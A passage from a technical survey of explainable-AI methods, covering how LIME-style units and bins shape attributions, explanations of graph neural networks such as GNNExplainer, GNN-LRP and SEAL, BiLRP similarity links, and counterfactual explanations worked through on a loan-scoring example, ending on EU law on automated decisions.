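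Methods that change one column at a time also create impossible applicants, such as one with an annual income of 40 thousand and a monthly income of 2.5 thousand. The model's training data may contain no such case, so its output there is a poor guide to its normal behaviour. An alternative is to fill in missing columns with values typical of people who share the applicant's known values, but then a column that the model ignores can receive a score. For example, if people in a certain postcode tend to earn less, knowing the postcode lowers the expected income and therefore the expected loan score, even if the model doesn't use postcode. Combining closely related columns into one unit avoids both problems, but readers no longer see a score for each column.

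### How the units limit what an explanation can mean

Sokol and Flach argue in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (2024) that the choice of units also determines which question an explanation answers. They use "interpretable representation" to mean a translation of the input into concepts that people understand, usually a list of ones and zeros like LIME's. A concept's score measures the difference between its presence and its absence, so the score's meaning depends on what the software does when a one becomes a zero.

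They consider text the easiest case because software can delete a word and most text classifiers will accept the shorter sentence. A simple list of words ignores their order, but a designer can add phrases as units. I think their view is slightly optimistic. Zaman and Belinkov point out that deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the training data, so a change in the output may reflect the strangeness of the text as well as the importance of the word.

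Software can't delete a superpixel from an image, so it has to cover it with something. LIME uses the superpixel's average colour. Sokol and Flach tested this on a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 84 per cent. They divided the photograph into 11 superpixels and covered all but one. Average colours left a blurred version of the picture, and the probability was still 78 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for random colours and 15 per cent for black.

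Larger tests on ImageNet photographs gave the same result. Average colours hid less information than any of the ten other colour schemes, and the gap grew as the superpixels became smaller and more uniform.

In a well-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf, but no husky, had snow behind it. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as something the classifier might use. Afterwards, 25 did. Sokol and Flach object that covering a patch of snow with its average colour, off-white, barely removes the snow. They are right that this makes the method unreliable for such images. But the flaw should make snow look less important than it is, and the classifier did rely on snow, so the example still shows that a heatmap can expose this kind of fault. Some of the students' improvement may have come from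 seeing the same photographs a second time.

Tables are the hardest case. LIME usually divides a numeric column into bins and records only whether a value falls into the same bin as the applicant's (1) or not (0). If the income bins are below 25, 25 to 45, and above 45, and the refused applicant is in the middle one, a 0 can mean either a lower or a higher income. Sokol and Flach show that the resulting scores depend on how many sample cases fall into each group and on the model's average output there.

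The loan formula shows how serious this can be. Suppose average income is 15 in the low bin, 35 in the middle bin and 55 in the high bin, and missed payments are equally common in all three. The table shows the score for "income between 25 and 45" in three samples.

| People outside the middle bin | Their average income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Three low earners for every high earner | 25 | +0.5 |
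| Equal numbers | 35 | 0 |
| Three high earners for every low earner | 45 | −0.5 |

The model, the applicant and the bins are the same in every row, so whoever chooses the sample can make the applicant's income appear to help the applicant, hurt them or make no difference. More bins would not prevent this, because LIME would still merge all of them except the applicant's.

Sokol and Flach recommend placing the boundaries where the model's output changes, and suggest using a decision tree to find them. LIME instead divides the data into four groups of equal size. On a set of house prices, a tree with 80 regions produced more uniform groups than equal-sized bins with 441 regions. The comparison favors the tree, because trees are trained to make their groups uniform, which is also what the test measured. The test also used real prices instead of a model's predictions. Still, the loan applicant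 would learn more from a boundary at 46 thousand, the income needed for approval with one missed payment, than from one chosen to put a quarter of all customers in each bin.

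## Subgraphs, walks and links between inputs

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a graph of a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Each node has features, such as a code for the atom's chemical element.

A graph neural network (GNN) updates the numbers at each node over several layers. In each layer, a node combines messages from all its neighbours and computes new numbers from the result and its previous numbers. In a molecular graph, an atom's numbers can depend on atoms up to three bonds away after three layers. To classify a whole molecule, the network pools the final numbers of all the atoms and applies one last formula.

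Software can display an explanation of a GNN by colouring each node or edge according to its attribution, like a heatmap. It can also draw only a selected subgraph, meaning some of the nodes and edges, or draw scored walks, which are the routes information takes from node to node through the layers.

### GNNExplainer: selecting a subgraph

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small subgraph that is enough for the model to make its prediction. They want the subgraph S, including the features of its nodes, that maximizes the mutual information

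I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

Y is the predicted class and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one class has a probability of 1. H(Y | S) is the entropy that remains when the model's input is only the subgraph S. H(Y) doesn't depend on the subgraph, so the best subgraph is the one with the lowest H(Y | S). Trying every subgraph is impractical, since even a molecule with 20 bonds has over a million possible sets of bonds.

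GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a value between 0 and 1, called the edge mask, and weakens the edge accordingly. It then adjusts the mask step by step to reduce

loss = −log P(predicted class | masked graph) + 0.005 × sum of the mask values

The first term uses the probability of the predicted class because a subgraph could also reduce uncertainty by making the model confident of a different class. The second is a size penalty. (A further term pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1.) Suppose a model predicts that a molecule is mutagenic, meaning that it causes mutations:

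| Bonds kept | Probability of "mutagenic" | −log P | Size penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.100 | 0.151 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.073 | 0.015 | 0.088 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.005 | 0.516 |

Keeping three bonds gives the lowest loss. A larger penalty could favour a smaller subgraph, so the size of the explanation depends partly on this setting. Finally, GNNExplainer removes the edges with low mask values.

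A second mask selects the same node features for every node in the subgraph. Setting hidden features to 0 would overlook features for which 0 is informative, so the method replaces them with values drawn from the data.

*Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) points out that these scores are never negative, so they don't show whether an edge or feature counts for or against the prediction. With the loss above, a bond that counts against the prediction would usually get a value near 0, as would a bond that has no effect on it.

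### What walk scores add

Edge scores can hide which edges work together. Suppose four nodes form a square with the edges AB, BC, CD and DA, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent. Two models compute

Model 1: 2 × AB × BC + 2 × CD × DA

Model 2: 2 × BC × CD + 2 × DA × AB

Both return 4 for the full square.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk A–B–C | 2 | 0 |
| Walk B–C–D | 0 | 2 |
| Walk C–D–A | 2 | 0 |
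| Walk D–A–B | 0 | 2 |
| Score of each edge | 1 | 1 |
| Output without AB and BC | 2 | 0 |

Splitting each walk's score equally between its two edges gives every edge a score of 1 in both models, and Shapley values give the same scores. A reader who saw only the edge scores would expect both outputs to fall to 2 if AB and BC were removed. The walk scores show that the second model's output would fall to 0, because each of its walks uses one of the removed edges.

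Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, compute such scores with a version of LRP called GNN-LRP. Ordinary LRP adds together everything a node receives from the layer above before passing it further back. GNN-LRP keeps a separate score for each route. In a simple network with one number per node, the rule is

R(J, K, L) = R(K, L) × λ_JK h_J / (sum over all nodes I of λ_IK h_I)

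Here h_J is the value of node J, λ_JK is the strength of its connection to K, and R(K, L) is the score of the route from K to L. If R(K, L) is 4 and half of K's value came from J, the walk J–K–L gets a score of 2. Each node also keeps some of its previous value, so a walk can stay at the same node for a layer.

In one experiment, Schnake and colleagues trained a GNN to classify the sentiment of sentences, using the grammatical links between words as edges. In one sentence, a simpler model that ignored word order treated "like" as positive even though it followed "didn't", while the GNN handled the combination correctly. The walks also showed that the GNN wrongly treated the name "Hugh Grant" as positive evidence and "Sandra Bullock" as negative.

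They also explained a network that predicts how much energy it takes to break a molecule apart. Across 1,000 molecules, double and triple bonds contributed more than single bonds, as chemists would expect, although the network's input doesn't include bond types.

To compare methods, they added nodes to an empty graph in the order each explanation suggested and tracked how quickly the output rose. They also removed nodes while trying to keep the output stable. They conclude that GNN-LRP is consistently the best method, but its lead over GNNExplainer is often small. On the synthetic graphs with one type of GNN, GNN-LRP scored 3.92 for adding nodes and GNNExplainer scored 3.81, compared with 1.39 for a random order. For sentiment, GNNExplainer was slightly ahead at adding nodes, with 20.23 against 20.05.

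The main drawback of walks is their number. Paracetamol has 20 atoms, so if every atom can exchange messages with every other, a three-layer network has 20⁴ = 160,000 possible walks. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) finds the highest-scoring walks without computing every score. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) uses a similar shortcut to add up the scores of the walks inside a chosen subgraph.

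### Reading a drawn graph

Even a few hundred walks can cover a molecule in overlapping lines, so Schnake and colleagues had to draw separate pictures of paracetamol for walks with zero, one, two and three edges. Large subgraphs are also hard to read. *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) summarizes them as recurring patterns that experts can search for. Ying and colleagues align ten explanations from the same class and take the median for each edge, which leaves the part that most of them share.

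A selected subgraph may also have several disconnected pieces. When a GNN classifies a single node, information has to reach that node along edges, so GNNExplainer tends to select one connected piece. When the GNN classifies a whole graph, its last step pools all the nodes, so the important parts may not be connected. Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest piece when the explanation should be a single chemical group. This gives a tidier picture, but if the model relied on two separate groups, readers would see only one.

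A graph's layout can suggest importance that the explanation method did not compute. A graph specifies connections but not positions, so drawing software has to choose the positions. Many layout programs place well-connected nodes near the centre, where readers may take them to be important whatever their scores. A long edge also gets more ink than a short one with the same score. The problem is smaller for molecules, which chemists draw according to shared conventions, than for networks of friendships or payments. Drawing the whole graph in grey and colouring the explanation within it at least keeps the positions independent of what the method selected.

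### Do the highlighted parts match known causes?

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs in which small patterns, such as a five-node "house", determined the correct labels. Its average accuracy in finding the patterns was 17.1 per cent higher than that of the alternatives. However, the researchers set the size of the subgraphs to the true size of the pattern, which a user wouldn't know. On MUTAG, a collection of molecules tested for mutagenicity, GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings and the chemical groups NO₂ and NH₂, which chemists associate with mutations.

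Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) argue in *B-XAIC Dataset* that MUTAG is a weak test because its laboratory results may also depend on subtler causes. They instead labelled 50,000 real molecules by explicit rules, such as whether the molecule contains phosphorus, so the correct explanation is the set of atoms that satisfies the rule.

Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025) tested several methods on these tasks in *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*. Each score below is the probability that a relevant atom ranks above an irrelevant one, so 0.5 is chance. Indole is a double-ring structure, and PAINS are patterns that cause false results in drug screening.

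| Method | Phosphorus | Indole | PAINS | More than four rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| SEAL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The first three methods explain a GNN that solved these four tasks almost perfectly, so GNNExplainer's chance-level results are a serious failure. Proszewska and colleagues suggest that this happens because mask-based methods are designed to preserve the prediction rather than locate the pattern, and may produce almost uniform masks.

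The ring-counting results are harder to interpret because a GNN could count rings without locating any of them. In a connected molecule, the number of rings equals the number of bonds minus the number of atoms plus 1. Naphthalene, for example, has 11 bonds and 10 atoms if hydrogen is left out, so it has two rings. If a GNN used this formula, an atom with two bonds would contribute nothing, even inside a ring, and a faithful explanation would get a poor score.

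SEAL is a GNN designed to be readable, so its row describes a different model from the other three. It divides a molecule into chemically meaningful fragments, computes one contribution per fragment, and adds them up:

prediction = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K + constant

A penalty during training discourages messages between fragments. With a weak penalty, a fragment's contribution can still include information from its neighbours.

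A correct explanation may also highlight nothing. If a model detects phosphorus, no atom should stand out in a molecule without any. SEAL gave at least one atom an unusually high or low score in about 84 per cent of such molecules. GNNExplainer did so in 33 per cent, but this lower figure is not good evidence that it works better, since it also failed to identify phosphorus in molecules that contained it.

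### A statistical test for graph saliency

Real data rarely comes with known causes, and a highlighted region may reflect only noise. In *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) test whether highlighted nodes differ in average feature value from low-scoring nodes.

An ordinary significance test would be misleading here, because a saliency map makes its selection using the same noisy data as the test, a problem statisticians call double-dipping. Similarly, if someone draws 280 random numbers and compares the ten highest with the ten lowest, the two groups will always differ.

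Nishino and colleagues correct for it by changing the comparison. Their p-value is the probability, if the two regions really have the same average, of a difference at least as large as the observed one among datasets that would have produced the same highlighted and low-scoring nodes:

p = P(|T(X)| > |T(X_obs)|, given the same selection)

T is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard deviation, X is a possible dataset and X_obs is the observed one. The calculation assumes normally distributed noise and a network made of piecewise linear steps. The piecewise linear steps let software work out exactly where the selection changes.

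On random graphs containing only noise, the new test gave false positives at the intended rate of 5 per cent, while the ordinary test gave more. A standard correction for multiple comparisons was useless because it has to allow for every possible selection of nodes. Each of the 256 nodes can be highlighted, low-scoring or neither, so there are 3²⁵⁶ selections, or about 10¹²².

They also applied the test to recordings of brain activity from 28 sensors, each divided into ten time windows, which gave a graph of 280 nodes. The test found a significant difference in an example with a known voltage shift after an image appeared. In an example without such a shift, it correctly found no significant difference, whereas the ordinary test found one.

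This test can help a neuroscientist discover where the brain responds, but it doesn't measure whether a saliency map is faithful to the model. If a GNN made its decision because of noise, a faithful map would highlight that noise and should usually fail the test. A map that missed what the model used could still pass if it highlighted a region with a real voltage shift.

### What chemists prefer

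Musiał and colleagues also asked people with at least a master's degree in chemistry to judge explanations of predicted solubility. Each of the 19 questions showed a molecule and nine unlabelled pictures, each with about half the atoms highlighted. Seven pictures came from SEAL and other explanation methods, and two were random, including one made from random fragments. Participants chose the picture that best showed which atoms make the molecule more soluble.

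SEAL was the most popular choice in 14 questions, and GNNExplainer in none. This is good evidence that SEAL's pictures agree with chemists' knowledge, but the study measured plausibility, because the question was about chemistry and not about what the model had done. The methods also explained different models, and SEAL's average error on solubility was somewhat larger than that of the best ordinary GNN (0.47 compared with 0.41). The penalty on messages between fragments was also very weak in SEAL's solubility model, so the contributions of the highlighted fragments may have partly depended on other fragments.

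### Links between two inputs

Some models compare two inputs and return a similarity score, for instance to find related pictures in an archive. Separate heatmaps for the two inputs can't show which part of one matched which part of the other. Suppose one model gives the codes 37 and 73 a score of 2 because both contain a 3 and a 7, while another gives the same score because it rewards a 3 opposite a 7. Heatmaps would mark all four digits in both cases, but lines between the digits would show which ones each model matched.

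Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, compute such links with a method called BiLRP. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products. BiLRP uses LRP to divide each number among the parts of its input and then combines the shares:

R(i, i′) = R₁(i) × R₁(i′) + R₂(i) × R₂(i′) + … + R_h(i) × R_h(i′)

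Here i is a part of the first input, i′ is a part of the second, and h is the length of the lists. Suppose the first number in the list for one animal photograph is 3, with 2 from the ear and 1 from the eye. For a second photograph it is 4, all from the ear. Their product, 12, splits into 8 for the link between the two ears and 4 for the link between the eye in the first photograph and the ear in the second.

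To check the method, Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count matches between two sequences of six digits. BiLRP's links were closer to the true matches than the links from three simpler methods. With photographs, it revealed unexpected reasons for similarity. Two frames of a footballer taking a corner kick matched partly because of the corner flag, which hadn't moved. When the researchers compared scanned astronomical tables, a general-purpose image network relied partly on the tables' borders, while a network they designed for the task matched pairs of digits.

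There are too many links to draw them all. Two images of 128 by 128 pixels have about 268 million pairs of pixels. Eberle and colleagues pooled the pixels into 256 patches per image, which still leaves 65,536 pairs, and then removed weak links and capped strong ones. For some pictures they also squared the scores, so a link with half the score had a quarter of the opacity. They warn that this can hide similarity that is spread over many features. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers have since applied BiLRP to text.

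### Graphs that are not in the data

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) describes BiLRP's output as a graph with edges between the features of two images. These edges represent what the model did and are not part of either image, whereas a highlighted bond is part of the molecule. The earlier graphs of image patches, which show which combinations suffice for a decision, also represent the model's behaviour.

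*Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues, 2023) calls an explanation multimodal if its medium differs from the input's, and lists graphs as one such medium. By that definition, a graph that explains an image classification is multimodal, but a subgraph of a molecule that was input as a graph is not.

Schnake and colleagues applied walks to the image classifier VGG-16 by treating it as a GNN whose nodes are positions in a grid. They drew arrows to show where each block of layers sent information. For a photograph labelled "dumbbell", earlier blocks detected the dumbbell and the arm holding it separately, and the last block combined them near the wrist. An ordinary heatmap could highlight both objects but not show that the network had merged them. However, each arrow points to the average of all the positions that received information from its starting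 point. If a patch contributed to two distant places, the arrow could end between them, where nothing important happened.

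## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is an input close to the original for which the model decides differently, whereas heatmaps, word scores and subgraphs mark parts of the original input. The refused loan applicant, who has an income of 30 thousand and one missed payment, has two simple counterfactuals, one with no missed payments and the other with an income of 46 thousand. Both score exactly 0, the minimum for approval.

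Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form for people affected by automated decisions. In their definition, a model returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and it would have returned p′ if those variables had been v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with all others unchanged. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. They call it the "closest possible world", an idea from the philosopher David Lewis's work on "if" sentences. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that Lewis considered similarity between worlds the main weakness of his theory. The same difficulty arises in software because someone has to choose a distance function.

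### Contrasts, causes and adversarial examples

A contrastive explanation gives the reason one outcome happened rather than another. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, call the actual outcome the fact and the outcome the user expected the foil. "The bank refused you rather than approving you because of your missed payment" is contrastive, but the applicant would need a counterfactual to know whether a clean record would have been enough. A counterfactual also depends on the foil. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe a borrower who only wants a loan at a low interest rate. A counterfactual for a high-interest loan may not help her get one she would accept.

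A counterfactual also makes no causal claim about the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. "If you weren't a Capricorn, they wouldn't trust you" can be true even though star signs have no effect on honesty. Similarly, the loan counterfactual describes the formula, without implying that people with clean records are more likely to repay or that the applicant could raise their income without changing anything else.

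Counterfactual explanations are most closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. The same search can produce both, and Wachter and colleagues call the smallest change that fools an image classifier "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Semantics and explanation* (2020), Browne and Swift also treat the two as formally equivalent, but they think the two differ in what the inputs mean to people, who can understand a change to an income column but not a change to thousands of pixel values.

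Freiesleben disagrees, because an adversarial example has to be misclassified and a counterfactual doesn't. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would still have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it becomes a 9, but no adversarial examples. Attackers also don't need the closest input, only one that fools the model. Misclassification seems the better distinction, but it is hard to apply to loans. Nobody knows whether an imaginary applicant with an income of 46 thousand would have repaid, so there is no correct label to compare with the model's.

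Methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples overlap in practice. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods of each kind are equivalent, and derives limits on how much their results can differ when they are not.

### The objective

Wachter and colleagues turn the search for a counterfactual x′ into a minimization:

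arg min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input and y′ is the desired output, so the first part penalizes missing the target.
- d(x, x′) is the distance from the original input x, so the second part penalizes large changes.
- λ sets how much the target matters compared with the distance. The software solves for x′, increases λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

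During training, an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to fit the data. Here the weights stay fixed and it adjusts the input.

The loan formula shows why λ has to grow. Suppose y′ is 0, only missed payments can change, and a change of one payment counts as a distance of 1. With λ = 1, the best solution removes only 0.22 of a missed payment and leaves the score at −0.63. With λ = 10 the score is −0.06, and with λ = 100 it is −0.006.

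For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all columns, after dividing each by that column's typical spread:

d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x′₁| / MAD₁ + |x₂ − x′₂| / MAD₂ + …

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of values from their median. If a bank's customers earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, the median is 40. The distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20, so the MAD is 10. At another bank, where customers earn 15, 20, 40, 60 and 90 thousand, the MAD is 20. Suppose both banks use the same loan formula and have a MAD of 1 for missed payments.

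| Spread of income | Distance to an income of 46 | Distance to no missed payments | Closest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1 | No missed payments |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1 | Income of 46 |

The applicant and the formula are the same in both rows, but one bank would tell the applicant about the missed payment and the other about income. Barocas and colleagues call this kind of scaling somewhat arbitrary, because the spread of other customers' incomes doesn't show how hard it is for this applicant to earn more. The formula also fails if more than half of a bank's customers have no missed payments, because the MAD of that column is then 0 and the software would have to divide by zero.

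Measuring distance by the sum of absolute changes tends to produce counterfactuals that alter few columns, while using squared changes tends to spread the changes over more columns. With a spread of 10 for income and 1 for missed payments, the closest counterfactual under a squared distance has an income of 34.5 thousand and 0.28 missed payments, which is impossible because missed payments are counted in whole numbers.

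Wachter and colleagues encountered both problems with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average (GPA), their admission test score (LSAT) and their race. They searched for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. At first the search returned meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 or −0.4, so they ran it once with race set to white and once with it set to black, and kept the result closer to the student's original data. The table shows the results for one white student with a below-average prediction.

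| Distance function | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared changes, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared changes, scaled by spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The unscaled version changes the GPA a lot because GPAs span a much smaller range than test scores, so even an impossible GPA counts as close to the real one. The last version is the easiest to put into words. If this student's LSAT score had been 34.9, the prediction would have been average.

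For both black students in the sample, the counterfactual also changed their race to white. This is direct evidence that the network used race. But for the same network, the counterfactuals for the white students didn't change race. So readers can't conclude that a column was irrelevant just because a counterfactual doesn't include it.

### Few changes, plausible values and possible actions

Later methods require more than closeness. A short list of changes is easier to read, but every change on it should also be necessary. Freiesleben imagines a counterfactual that is the same as the closest one except that it also changes the applicant's gender. The applicant would think gender mattered even if the model ignored it. Software can catch unnecessary changes by undoing each one separately and rerunning the model.

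Even then, the remaining changes are sufficient for a different decision, but other changes could also produce one. A clean record would get the applicant the loan, but so would a higher income. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), nearly all existing methods produce sufficient reasons of this kind for single cases.

A counterfactual is plausible if the changed input could exist. For a model that predicts diabetes risk, Wachter and colleagues restrict values to the range in the training data. This rules out absurd values for individual features, but not absurd combinations, such as annual and monthly incomes that don't match.

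A plausible change may still be impossible for a person to make. In one diabetes counterfactual, a woman's risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3. A doctor might find this useful, but the patient can't simply choose her insulin level. Some methods therefore keep certain features, such as age, fixed. *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (2024) describes one called AR, which respects such limits but, at least in the paper's tests, requires a logistic regression model.

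Protecting columns is not enough when one action changes several of them. Barocas and colleagues give the example of income and time in the current job. Suppose the loan formula also adds 0.2 points per year in the job, its constant is −2.1 instead of −1.5, and the refused applicant has been in the same job for three years. The score is still −0.8, and the counterfactual is still an income of 46 thousand. If the applicant finds a new job at that salary, their time in the job drops to zero, the score is −0.6, and the loan is refused again. If the applicant stays for two more years and gets raises to 38 thousand, the score reaches 0, which is enough for approval.

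*Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) therefore proposes searching for the smallest action instead of the nearest input, using a causal model to predict what else each action would change. This is the right way to generate advice if someone has the causal model. Wachter and colleagues had already argued in 2017 that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public, and that counterfactuals have uses that don't need them. For example, an applicant can use a counterfactual to check for errors in the data. If it mentions a missed payment that never happened, the applicant can spot the mistake without knowing how a missed payment would affect anything else.

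No single counterfactual suits everyone, so Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, generate several at once. Their method, DiCE, searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to c_k that minimize the following objective, as given in *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023):

(1/k) × Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) × Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × diversity(c₁, …, c_k)

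The first two terms are averages of the miss and the distance, much as in the earlier objective. The third rewards counterfactuals that differ from one another. Two counterfactuals a distance D apart have a diversity of 1 − 1/(1 + D)². With spreads of 10 and 1, "no missed payments" and "income of 46" are 2.6 apart, so their diversity is 0.92. "No missed payments" and "no missed payments and an income of 31" are 0.1 apart, so their diversity is 0.17. DiCE would therefore favour the first pair unless λ₂ were very small.

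### From an edited row to a generated image

In a table, a counterfactual is a copy of the original row with some cells changed. Several copies can be hard to compare. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) uses language models to explain such a set. It shows a person whom a model predicts will earn less than $50,000, alongside five DiCE counterfactuals predicted to earn more. Counterfactuals can also be written as rules, as in the LORE method, or as sentences about a video.

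For text, the simplest edit is deletion. In the earlier "not good" example, deleting "not" raises the review's score from −1.5 to 2, while deleting "good" leaves it negative. This counterfactual shows the reversal clearly, which the word scores couldn't. But deletion can't produce every useful change, since a review that consists only of the word "awful" needs a replacement word.

Language models can rewrite the text instead. In iFlip, introduced in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model edits the text and the classifier labels the result. If the label is not the desired one, the language model tries again with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence, a list of important words or a written critique. It stops as soon as the classifier gives the desired label, because further edits can undo the change.

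The table compares iFlip with two other methods, all using the language model Qwen3-32B. FIZLE prompts the model once for a minimal edit. Causal What-Ifs lets the model revise its own edits without outside feedback. The similarity score is based on numerical representations of the two texts, and 1 means that they match.

| Method | Film reviews: labels changed | Similarity | News topics: labels changed | Similarity |
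|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 68% | 0.90 | 16% | 0.86 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 85% | 0.82 | 44% | 0.57 |
| iFlip, written critique | 98% | 0.88 | 73% | 0.54 |
| iFlip, combined feedback | 97% | 0.87 | 98% | 0.47 |

A counterfactual text must change the classifier's label, so checking with the classifier is a clear improvement. Changing a few words can reverse the opinion in a film review, but changing a news article's topic seems to require rewriting much of it. A reader who compares two largely different articles learns little about which words mattered. Wang and colleagues also found that people preferred iFlip's texts, but only three people rated them, on ten examples.

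Software can hide regions of an image until the label changes. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes CFNOW, which handles tables, images and text by converting them all into table-like features. It first finds any change that alters the decision, then refines that change so the result is closer to the original. An image might become a row with one column per superpixel, each either visible or hidden. As with LIME, the result depends on what fills the hidden regions. Hiding regions also can't show what was missing from the image. To show that the network would have recognized the bronzed cowbird if its pale eye had been red, software has to paint the eye red.

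An unrestricted search over pixels rarely produces a sensible change to an image. Freiesleben shows two changes to handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. The first alters the line at the lower left of a 6, turning it into a 5 for both the classifier and a human reader. The second adds a few scattered dots around a 0, which makes the classifier label it as a 5. Possible arrangements of pixels far outnumber realistic digits, so the nearest image with a different label is usually one that the classifier never learned to handle.

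A search for a realistic image therefore needs a model of what real images look like. One approach is to train a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image, and search over z instead of pixels:

λ × (f(G(z)) − y′)² + d(x, G(z))

Software can then display G(z) beside the original. Every candidate looks roughly like a training photograph, but the generator may make changes that the classifier didn't need. For the classifier that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies, a generator trained on the same photographs might turn a husky into a wolf by adding snow and lengthening the muzzle, because the wolves in those photographs had longer muzzles and stood in snow. The snow would change the classifier's answer, but a reader might credit the muzzle. Restoring the husky's muzzle and running the classifier again would show whether the longer muzzle was needed.

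A generator can also hide a classifier's faults. The dots around the 0 fool the digit classifier, but a generator that produces only realistic digits would never draw them. Unrestricted counterfactuals are therefore better for finding inputs that fool a classifier, although realistic ones are better for learning how it treats ordinary images.

### Too many answers, and advice that expires

The loan applicant has infinitely many counterfactuals, since any combination of a higher income and fewer missed payments that reaches a score of 0 counts as one. Whoever picks one has some power over the applicant. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could choose the counterfactual that leads to the most profitable interest rate. Methods that favour easy changes can also hide that a decision depended largely on something the applicant cannot change, such as race.

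US credit law instead requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, usually no more than four. Official guidance suggests choosing the factors where the applicant fell furthest below the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. The lender's notice can name a factor the applicant can't change, which matters to someone who wants to contest the decision. But lenders needn't tell the applicant how much a factor would have to change, or even in which direction.

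Giving people several counterfactuals reduces the lender's power to choose for them, but it also reveals more of the model. "No missed payments and an income of 30 thousand" and "one missed payment and an income of 46 thousand" both lie exactly on the approval boundary. Anyone who knows that the loan model is linear can work out from these two points that it requires an income of 30 thousand plus 16 thousand per missed payment, and can then predict every decision. Reconstructing a neural network would take many more points, but Barocas and colleagues expect lenders to resist methods that expose their models.

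Advice can also become outdated because lenders regularly retrain their models, for example after a recession or because borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. Suppose the applicant reaches an income of 46 thousand, but the bank has meanwhile lowered the constant in its formula from −1.5 to −1.7. The score is now −0.2, and the bank refuses again. The closest counterfactual is especially fragile because it has no margin. If the bank had aimed for a score of 0.3, it would have recommended an income of 52 thousand, which still passes under the new formula. However, the applicant would then have to earn 6 thousand more than the old formula required.

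According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues answer that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has changed. This would protect applicants when a lender retrains its model, and would give lenders a reason to recommend changes they are willing to honour. It wouldn't necessarily help the applicant who changed jobs, because the counterfactual assumed that everything else would stay the same.

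A counterfactual that gives only one value can also lead people to overshoot it. For example, a model might favour people who have been in their job for two to four years over those who have stayed for five or more. Someone who is told only "three years" could wait too long. An interval, such as "between two and four years", would prevent this mistake.

### What EU law asks for

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does, for automated decisions with significant effects. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

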